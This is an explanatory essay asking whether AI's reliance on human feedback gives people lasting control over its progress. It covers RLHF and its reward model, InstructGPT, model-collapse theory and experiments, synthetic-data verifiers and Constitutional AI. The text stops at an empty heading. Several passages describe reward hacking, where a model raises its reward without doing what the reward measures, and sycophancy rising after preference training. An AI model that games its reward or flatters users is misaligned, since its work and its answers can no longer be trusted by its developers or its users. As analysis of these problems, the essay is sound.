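# Is dependence on human feedback a durable point of human control over AI improvement?

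## Where human judgement enters AI training

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Prediction alone makes a model fluent but not very useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, asked its model GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments instead. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 also trained on human feedback, wrote the story. Human feedback means people's judgements of a model's outputs, which developers use to train the model or to decide what happens to it next.

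If models need people's judgement to improve, then whoever supplies that judgement has some control over the speed and direction of AI progress. The idea is attractive, partly because it seems to require no new law or technology. Whether it is correct depends on how developers build models and what people contribute at each stage.

### From raw text to release

Training begins with pretraining. Developers feed the model a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. The human contribution at this stage is the text, which people mostly wrote for other reasons, and nobody grades anything. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, reports more than ten trillion tokens of training text for that model. The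 sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from OpenAI's own crawler, conversations with ChatGPT users whose settings allow it, and synthetic data (training data produced by a model).

Pretraining also takes most of the time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of building an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger version took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 AI chips, and pretraining and its follow-on stages took up about 47 of those days.

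The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to answer by training on prompts paired with good answers. People used to write most of these examples, but models now write many of them, including the long worked reasoning in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer is given a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model to raise that reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of people's preferences, trained on their comparisons of answers. Developers can instead have an AI model make the comparisons (RLAIF), or have a verifier, a program such as a test suite or an answer key, check whether the answer is correct (RLVR).

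People expressed very few of the preferences used in Olmo 3's preference training. Their contribution was to set a rule of thumb for ranking answers and to choose a model as judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 pairs, the developers took one answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and counted the larger model's answer as better. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

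Developers test models throughout development and use the results to guide their work as well as to grade the models. Ettinger and colleagues built a suite of benchmarks for small trial models so that they could choose training data before paying for a full run. People also take part in testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, mentions paid crowd workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make models misbehave. Anthropic staff then decide whether the model crosses any of the company's risk thresholds.

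After a model is trained, somebody decides whether to release it. In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because its capabilities had risen so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

So people supply five different things, and it matters which of them somebody proposes to withhold.

| Input | What people do | A current example |
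|---|---|---|
| Existing text | Write for their own purposes; developers collect the result | Web pages in GPT-6 Astra's training data |
| Ratings of outputs | Compare or score a model's answers | Crowd workers' choices between answers for Anthropic |
| Written principles and rubrics | State in words what a good answer is | The constitution, a statement of values that guides Claude's training |
| Tasks and verifiers | Set problems and write the programs that check solutions | Office work that professionals turned into training data for OpenAI |
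| Decisions about what to train and release | Choose data, methods, thresholds and dates | The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview |

Strictly speaking, human feedback includes only ratings and the decisions people make by looking at outputs. The other human inputs matter because developers can substitute one input for another. For example, an expert can write a rubric (a list of criteria for scoring an answer) once, and an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's output) can then apply it a million times.

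It is hard to establish how far the leading companies have replaced human preference data with machine-generated data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists "preference data" among the material used to train Claude Opus 5 but does not separate human from machine data. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown. He adds that the other main use of human data is now in writing prompts and in hard tasks at the limit of models' abilities.

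### One comparison, step by step

RLHF predates its use in chatbots. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the score that a learning program usually gets from its environment with the judgement of a human overseer, who looked at two short stretches of the program's behaviour and picked the better one. From the start, the researchers wanted to ask the overseer for as few of these comparisons as possible.

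To give feedback on a language model, a person compares two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Somebody asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. The rater did not have to write anything, which is much of the method's appeal because, as Lambert points out, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

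A single choice says nothing about answers that no rater has seen. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. To tie those numbers to the raters' choices they use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a value of 1.5 and B a value of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that raters would choose A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Values of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability because only the difference enters the formula, so a reward of 1.5 has no meaning by itself.

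Training compares this prediction with the rater's actual choice. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to that choice. The error is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training shifts the reward model's parameters to reduce the error, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers to prompts that no rater saw.

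The raters are not needed from this point on. The language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Without constraints, this process tends to go wrong. The reward model copies the raters' judgement imperfectly, and the language model can drift towards answers that score well only because of those imperfections. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward should measure.

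The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the starting point, which is the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. Each answer's score becomes

score = r − β × ln(probability now / probability at the start)

where β sets how strong the penalty is. Take β = 0.2. An ordinary answer has a reward of 2, and the model gives it half the time both before and after training. It keeps its 2, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. An odd answer has a reward of 3, but the model used to give it once in a thousand tries and now gives it half the time. It loses 0.2 × ln(500), about 1.24, and ends at 1.76, below the ordinary answer. The average of that logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so papers speak of a KL penalty. It also limits what raters can achieve, because it holds the model near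 what the text and the demonstrations taught it.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues put these steps together for InstructGPT in 2022. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked between four and nine answers to each of another 33,000. Ranking was efficient because a single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs to compare. The reinforcement-learning step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

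Human feedback had a large effect. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They also preferred it to a model trained on demonstrations alone in about 73% of comparisons, the best single measure here of what the ratings added. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of its own graders by asking a separate group who had produced none of the training data. That group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate.

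Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The effect of a modest number of human judgements also extended to tasks that were rare in the fine-tuning data, such as following instructions in languages other than English and answering questions about code.

### The claim, and three questions that decide it

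InstructGPT is the best argument for human leverage over AI. Rankings from forty people improved a model's usefulness, as judged by them and other raters, more than a hundredfold increase in its size did. This result leads easily to the strongest form of the claim, which is that AI models cannot keep improving without human ratings. On this view, the people who supply the ratings can, without owning any chips, slow AI by refusing to rate or redirect it by rewarding different things.

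Three questions decide whether that is true of ratings, or of any other human input:

1. Do gains in capability need it, or would a substitute do?
2. Could any person or body actually withhold it or change it?
3. Is the judgement accurate enough to steer by?

An input that AI improvement needs may be a bottleneck, meaning that its shortage sets the pace of improvement. It is a control point only if someone can also withhold it or use it to steer that improvement. Rain, for example, may be the bottleneck for a harvest, but it isn't a control point because no farmer controls it.

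Soon after ChatGPT appeared, people began arguing about whether training needed human ratings. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one participant credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, as it was roughly the only difference from GPT-3. Another replied that the underlying model had improved considerably since GPT-3, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the demonstrations-only model suggests that ratings added something. But people wrote the demonstrations too, so both participants were arguing about human inputs. Olmo 3 is harder to reconcile with the claim that human ratings are needed, because its preference-training stage used machine-made preference pairs instead.

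There are proposals for how people could withhold data from AI developers. Vincent (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argues that the people who produce information should bargain collectively through trusted intermediaries. *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* adds the options of sending data to a competitor or deliberately spoiling it, and suggests that data for evaluating models may give the most leverage in the short term.

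Some people will refuse to provide data if they know what is at stake. Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard University, describes an experiment in which 41% of workers who had watched an explanation of AI training declined to share their past survey data for a $10 bonus, compared with 25% of those who had not. The other 59% of the informed workers accepted. A boycott of ratings would need a much higher rate of refusal, because a company can hire other raters. InstructGPT's second group of contractors came from the same vendors as the first and took no screening test, yet their preferences were much the same.

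Raters who stay and try to redirect the model may also lack the authority to do so. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles a rater might have: extending the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time for, providing evidence about some fact, or holding authority as a representative of the public. If a rater's role is only to extend the designers' judgement, the designers have no reason to defer when they think the rater got it wrong. On Coyne's account, authority requires a random or representative group of raters, and probably the designers' consent.

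InstructGPT's contractors mostly fit the first description. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases, and chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. A contractor with a different idea of where AI should go would have seemed bad at the job.

Human ratings are also imperfectly accurate. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater, so much of the training signal was one person's opinion. Some errors are also systematic. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews research finding that human raters, and the automatic judges that imitate them, favour long answers, confident answers and answers that agree with the user. Removing human raters does not fix this. In the smaller Olmo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user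 to please them) more than doubled after preference training on machine-generated pairs.

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each turned the same pretrained model into an assistant. The agents chose the data and wrote the training code, while people only judged the results. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it.

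Eight of the ten models improved relative to a reference model from NVIDIA, even after a statistical correction for answer length and formatting. Every agent also got extra training time, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the votes. Changes in human ratings were unrelated to changes in benchmark scores, most of which were small. The model that gained most with voters had lengthened its typical answer from 61 tokens to 508. The longer answers may be more helpful, since 61 tokens is very short, or they may be padded, and the votes alone are not enough to tell which.

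An input can be necessary for AI training but hard to withhold. Text is currently one example. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Olmo 3 all started from trillions of tokens, and repeated training on model-written text risks model collapse, a loss of quality and variety. OpenAI's crawler is designed to respect a site owner's instruction to keep out, but each instruction removes only one site from an enormous supply. The release of Claude Mythos Preview was easy to withhold but not necessary for the model's development or use. Anthropic withheld it, but the model already existed and Anthropic's partners were using it.

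## Theory and tests of models trained on their own output

Model collapse, in which models get worse when they train on text that models wrote, is the main theoretical reason to think that AI cannot do without people. If it occurs, AI progress needs something models cannmake for themselves, and people are the obvious source. The implications for human control depend on conditions that are easy to miss in a summary, so it helps to work through the mathematics of the simplest case, which takes only a few lines.

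### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

We start with a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², where variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. We draw n samples and fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Then we discard the samples, draw n new ones from the fitted curve, and fit again.

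The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, m:

fitted variance = [(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²] / n

Measured from the true mean μ, the squared distances would add up to nσ² on average. But m sits in the middle of the samples, so they lie closer to m than to μ. Measuring from m lowers the total by exactly n(m − μ)². The mean of n samples has variance σ²/n, so the reduction averages σ² and the expected total is (n − 1)σ². Dividing by n gives

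expected fitted variance = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

Each round multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, so after k rounds it is (1 − 1/n)^k × σ². With n = 100, a single round removes 1% of the expected variance, which is too little to notice, but a hundred rounds leave 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original. The median run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs in which the curve happened to widen raise the average.

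Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at σ² in every round. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors tends to shrink. For example, multiplying by 1.5 and then by 0.5 gives 0.75. Once the curve has narrowed, the next round uses only samples drawn from the narrower curve.

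The speed of collapse depends on the sample size. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, find that with n samples per round, the spread disappears after roughly n rounds, so it lasts about ten times as long with ten times as much data. They also analyse a toy language in which each word has a fixed probability, and a word missing from one round's samples never returns. A word that occurred λ times in the original data survives k rounds with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). Over 100 rounds, this lower bound is 63% for a word that occurred 100 times and 1% for a word that occurred once.

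With trillions of tokens per round, sampling error alone would take a very long time to erase anything common. Shumailov and colleagues identify two other sources of error that more data does not fix. The model may be unable to represent the data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit.

### The language-model experiment in *Nature*

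In *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original data, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original. To look for both in language models, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They repeated this process for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times with different random seeds.

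The measure was perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut it from 115 to an average of 34. When later generations trained on none of the original articles, performance fell, and the paper reports that perplexity rose from 20 to 28. The 20 does not match the 34 given elsewhere for real data, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original articles, the degradation was minor.

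Given a passage about medieval church towers, the initial model continued with muddled but recognisable text about church architecture. The ninth generation continued the same passage with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised repeated phrases, so repetition was a symptom of the decline rather than its cause.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that long-term learning requires access to the original data and a continuing supply of data that language models did not generate. They expect records of genuine human interactions to become more valuable as generated text fills the web. Their experiment gives only limited support to the idea that people therefore hold a control point, because it used a small model and a narrow dataset, and its harsher version discarded the original data, which developers do not have to do.

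### Replacing data and accumulating it

On the real web, new text is added to the old text rather than replacing it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared adding data with replacing it in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. The true relationship includes random noise with variance σ². In round 1, the model learns its weights from T real examples. In every later round, the latest model produces new answers for the inputs in those T examples, with fresh noise added, and the next model learns from these answers, with or without the earlier data.

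If each batch replaces the one before it, the expected test error after k rounds, which Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already worked out, is

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × k

If each batch joins the pile, the error is

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

The sum in brackets stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, however many terms it has. With 10 inputs, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the fraction in front equals 0.1. After 100 rounds, the error is 10 if each batch replaces the last and 0.16 if batches accumulate. Accumulation gives a smaller error because the batch from round i is only one of i batches when it arrives, so its noise shifts the fitted weights by 1/i as much as it would alone. Squaring that shift gives the factor of 1/i².

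Keeping the real examples matters, and the quantity of data alone does not explain the result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a case in which each model learns from a purely synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one. The bracket then becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which grows slowly but without limit, and the error in the example reaches 0.52 after 100 rounds.

Under the second formula, "avoiding collapse" means that the damage from synthetic data is limited, not that the model improves. Its error in every later round is higher than in round 1, when it had seen only real examples.

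Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories containing 470 million tokens. They measured cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct next token. Lower loss is better.

| Model (parameters) | Round 1 | Round 4, data replaced | Round 4, data accumulated |
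|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (9 million) | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2 (12 million) | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2 (42 million) | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2 (126 million) | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

By round 10, the GPT-2 model trained on replaced data had reached a loss of 2.91. The models trained on accumulated data improved slightly, but their growing datasets also gave them more training steps, so the synthetic stories may have contributed little to the improvement. In the test that matched the amount of data but used only synthetic stories, the GPT-2 model's loss at round 4 was 2.18, better than with plain replacement but clearly worse than with accumulation.

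The method of sampling the stories also made a large difference. With a setting that strongly favours likely tokens, the same small model's loss rose to 9.85 by round 10. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which also favours likely sequences, so some of the decline they observed may come from beam search rather than from recursive training itself.

There is an oddity in the TinyStories test that matters for the question of human control. The "real" data was itself synthetic, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. What kept the small models from collapsing was a fixed body of good text from outside the loop, and no person had written it. (People did, of course, write most of what the GPT models had learned from.)

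Accumulation works better in some settings than in others. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, error still rose with accumulated data, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes earlier findings that accumulating a large amount of synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that the guarantees for accumulated data depend on technical conditions requiring the models to be well-behaved.

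Experiments that mix synthetic and natural data have also produced conflicting results. According to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a small share of synthetic data has done marked harm in some settings, while in others researchers have reduced collapse or avoided it completely. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it as collapse only if the error grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as error much higher than it would be with the same amount of natural data. The second definition is closer to what matters for AI progress, and a model could collapse under it without collapsing under the first.

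Changes to the training method can also delay collapse. In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed that models give unusually high probabilities to text they generated themselves. They changed the training loss to ignore any token whose probability was already above a threshold, so that training focused on less predictable text. In their six-stage test, they added some fresh human text at each stage and had the latest model rewrite all the older text, so the share of human text fell from 100% to about 15%. The new loss required no additional human judgement and let models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before performance collapsed.

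### What a verifier adds

In the experiments so far, everything a model generated went into the next model's training, good or bad. Developers rarely train on unfiltered output, and filtering changes the theory because the filter can add information that the generating model lacks.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem from linear algebra to show that a model can generate many good answers that it cannot pick out. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network inside large language models, on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its most likely answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of test matrices. When the model produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was that accurate in only 19.2%.

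A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers, 50 times the original dataset, did worse than the model that generated them. When an exact checker kept only the accurate answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

How good does the checker have to be? Feng and colleagues answer this for a two-class problem with unlimited synthetic data. Let p be the share of synthetic labels that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right label, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The kept data then contains right and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − p)φ to pψ. Right labels are in the majority as long as p is below

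p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The trained model is perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below this breakdown point, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if it is above. With no filtering, ψ equals φ and the breakdown point is 0.5. A verifier that keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 0.75, so a generator that is wrong 70% of the time can still produce a perfectly accurate successor. The jump is this sudden only with infinite data, but the result shows why an imperfect verifier can be good enough.

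A stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier. In a test on news summaries, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a large dataset and had it summarise all the articles. Llama 3 wrote better summaries, but using it to choose among Llama 2's worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama 2's own selections worked better. The best selector compared each generated summary with the professionally written summary of the same article. Training on the top eighth of the generated summaries chosen this way beat training on the entire human-written set.

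That last result can support opposite conclusions about human input, because synthetic summaries outperformed human ones as training data, but the selector used the human summaries to choose the synthetic ones.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the cycle of generating, filtering and retraining is repeated many times with a slightly wrong verifier. The setting is again linear regression. The verifier gives only yes or no answers, and it accepts an example if the example is close enough to the predictions of some set of weights θ_c, which may differ from the true weights.

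One round of filtering removes extreme examples, which reduces random error but also biases the model towards θ_c. If the verifier is nearly right, the reduction in error outweighs the bias and the model improves. Over many rounds, the model converges to θ_c, provided that the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but still to θ_c.

The same verifier can improve a weak model and make a strong one worse. Suppose a model has a single weight whose true value is 10, and the verifier's centre is 9. A weak model that starts at 6 will move towards 9, and its error will fall from 4 to 1. A strong model that starts at 10.2 will also move towards 9, but its error will rise from 0.2 to 1.

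Yi and colleagues found a similar pattern in a generator of handwritten digits that had learned from only 500 real images. They retrained it 40 times, each time on the tenth of its output for each digit that a verifier rated best. Its final score was 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. The verifier had itself been trained on those 60,000 images, and much of the generator's improvement therefore came from them through the verifier. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

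Repeated rounds of training are more attractive when the verifier is exact. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that measures each answer's error perfectly and accepts answers within a set tolerance. If that tolerance is small compared with the random variation in the model's answers, and enough answers pass, each round shrinks the original model's error by a constant factor without anyone having to supply new answers.

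Stricter checking leaves fewer examples to train on, and Sheen and Zhou find that in some settings with partial updates to the model, the error first falls and then rises as the tolerance tightens. Some randomness in the answers helps, because without it the verifier mostly passes examples that the model already fits well, and the model learns little from them.

The same difficulty appears with real language models. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at individual skills instead of average scores. After training on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems, Llama 3 improved at some things it already did well, such as problems about money, and got worse in weak areas such as algebra and scheduling. The researchers then generated new problems aimed at each model's failures and used a stronger model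 to check the answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 72.9% on four reasoning benchmarks, compared with 71.9% after training on human data and 71.1% before either. The gain over human data is small, but a smaller Qwen model showed a similar one.

### When the model is its own verifier

Developers don't always have a stronger model or an exact checker, and the developer of the best model has no stronger one to use. A model may be able to check its own work instead, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Human ratings were appealing partly for the same reason.

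Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this into a number. Let J(f) be the average score of model f on some task. A verifier g scores f's answers, and the answers are reweighted accordingly, for instance by discarding everything below a threshold. The generation-verification gap is the improvement this produces:

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after filtering by g) − J(f)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right, and the verifier keeps 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 kept, 60% are right, up from 40%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. If the verifier had kept right and wrong answers at equal rates, the gap would be zero and retraining on the kept answers would be pointless. In self-improvement, the same model generates and verifies the answers. One round of retraining can then improve accuracy by roughly the gap, minus whatever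 the model fails to learn.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of models from 2023 and 2024, sampling 128 answers per question. The smallest models had almost no gap in mathematics. With some methods of checking, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew with pretraining computation. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point at every size tested, presumably because a model that lacks a fact can neither state it nor recognise it.

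On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models improved meaningfully by filtering their own answers, even though Sudoku should be an ideal case because checking a completed grid is far easier than solving one. One model with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8% of puzzles unaided and gained a further 17 points from filtering.

Repeating the process soon stopped helping. On school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, perhaps because they rejected unusual but correct answers.

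Current models are far stronger than the ones in this study, and if the trend with computation has continued, they have more to gain from checking their own answers. The limit of two or three rounds may therefore not hold for them. But Song and colleagues' reason for expecting some limit, that the loop adds no new information, does not depend on model size. A model that filters its own answers to the same questions draws out abilities it already has. Feng and colleagues' Llama 2 did improve by selecting its own summaries, but it was also summarizing many articles that had not been in its training set.

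### From outside information to human control

So the core of the argument from model collapse is sound. Without outside information, models trained on their own output cannot be relied on to improve for long, and they get worse if each generation's output replaces the last. This gives people a point of control only if the outside information comes from them and they can withhold it.

The theorems do not require a human source. Yi and colleagues say that their verifier could be a person or a better model. It could also be a program, as in the eigenvalue experiment, where it was a short calculation. A person has to build or choose such a verifier, but that is a different kind of dependence from needing someone to judge the answers.

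Writers can no longer withhold most of the text that would be needed, because Common Crawl and the AI companies already have copies. Taking down a page does not remove it from those copies. A court or a regulator might order a company to delete data, but that power would belong to the state, and writers could not force the deletion by themselves.

The stock is also large. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, citing an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues, put the eventual limit on dataset growth at about one quadrillion tokens, a hundred times the ten trillion that OpenAI gives as a minimum for GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's dataset may be well above the minimum and much of the world's text is not worth training on. But even a third of the estimate would be more than thirty times the minimum.

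People can still withhold new writing, which would hurt models in some ways because no archive contains next year's events. But preventing collapse may require only small amounts of new writing. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves for the bell curve that repeated fitting stays accurate with any fixed share of real data above zero. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. With less real data, the estimates take longer to become accurate, so a partial boycott would slow learning in this model without stopping it.

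The more serious difficulty with new text may be telling whether a person or a model wrote it. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SynthSentry* that keeping human text alongside synthetic text is easier if a developer can separate them. Their screening tool compares a collection of text with a sample from before language models were widely used. In a small fine-tuning test, they found no loss of accuracy from synthetic contamination, so the practical harm of failing to separate the two remains unclear. If the harm turns out to be large, old archives will become more valuable. Shumailov and colleagues describe this as a first-mover advantage, which would go to whoever collected the web early, including the leading AI companies.

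The result most favorable to human control comes from Yi and colleagues' theoretical model of filtered training, in which a verifier that only answers yes or no determines the system's final state, however much synthetic data the trained model produces. Someone who controlled the verifier would therefore steer the outcome. But the developer normally chooses the verifier, just as it chooses its raters.

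The regression theory assumes one true set of weights that a perfect model would find, but Yi and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may have no single true model. The theory also leaves out that developers draw on several models at once and change their methods from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues and Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested for collapse in language models with at most 126 million parameters, over no more than ten rounds. Song and colleagues repeated self-filtering with models of up to 72 billion parameters, but only on mathematics problems.

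The theory also looks less dependent on people than it is, because nearly all these set-ups supply the questions and only the answers are synthetic. The regression models receive inputs from the correct distribution in every round, and the summarising models receive news articles that journalists wrote. A model that also has to invent its questions can drift towards what it already does well, as Luo and colleagues observed when generation had no target.

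The verifiers are also idealised. They stay fixed, and in Feng and colleagues' theorem their mistakes are independent. Reward hacking breaks both assumptions. As the model produces more of the wrong answers that pass, the verifier accepts a larger share of wrong answers and may cross the breakdown point.

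## Experiments that replaced human raters with AI raters

In theory, a model trained on filtered output converges on what its verifier favors, whether the verifier is a person or a machine. Ordinary programs can't check most chatbot answers, so the obvious alternative to a human verifier is another language model, which Anthropic tried in 2022.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless chatbot without having people label harmful answers. They started with a model that had been trained on human ratings only to be helpful. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app.

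In the first stage, the model critiqued and revised its own answers. In one example, it had helped a user with a hack against a neighbour. An instruction told it to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replied that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. A second instruction told it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against the hack. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 such pairs of instructions, called principles, and put each answer through four rounds of critique and revision, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

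The second stage follows RLHF, except that an AI compares the answers. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a provocative prompt. A separate feedback model picks one based on a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Its choices become training data for the reward model.

A human rater usually just picks A or B, but the feedback model also gives a probability. Suppose it gives A 80%. If p is the reward model's own prediction that A wins, the training error is

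error = −0.8 × ln(p) − 0.2 × ln(1 − p)

The error is lowest at p = 0.8, where the two rewards differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With a flat verdict of "A", the error would keep falling as the difference grew, which pushes the reward model towards extreme scores. Bai and colleagues found that the graded labels worked much better. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

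Only the harmlessness labels came from AI. The reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled by AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by people, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. They also wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and a model generated the rest. Bai and colleagues expected that a model could be trained to be helpful without human labels too, but they did not test this.

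Crowd workers chatted with pairs of models and chose between their replies. They found the constitutional chatbot more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The test was somewhat unfair to the second chatbot, because the workers applied a standard that its raters had not used. The raters who labeled harmlessness had chosen the less harmful answer, which was often evasive. For the test, Anthropic told workers to prefer an answer that engaged with the question over an equally harmless one that dodged it.

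That change of standard also shows why a developer might like a constitution. Adding a principle takes only a sentence and some computing time, whereas new instructions to human raters don't affect a reward model until the raters have labelled a new dataset.

### RLAIF and RLHF side by side

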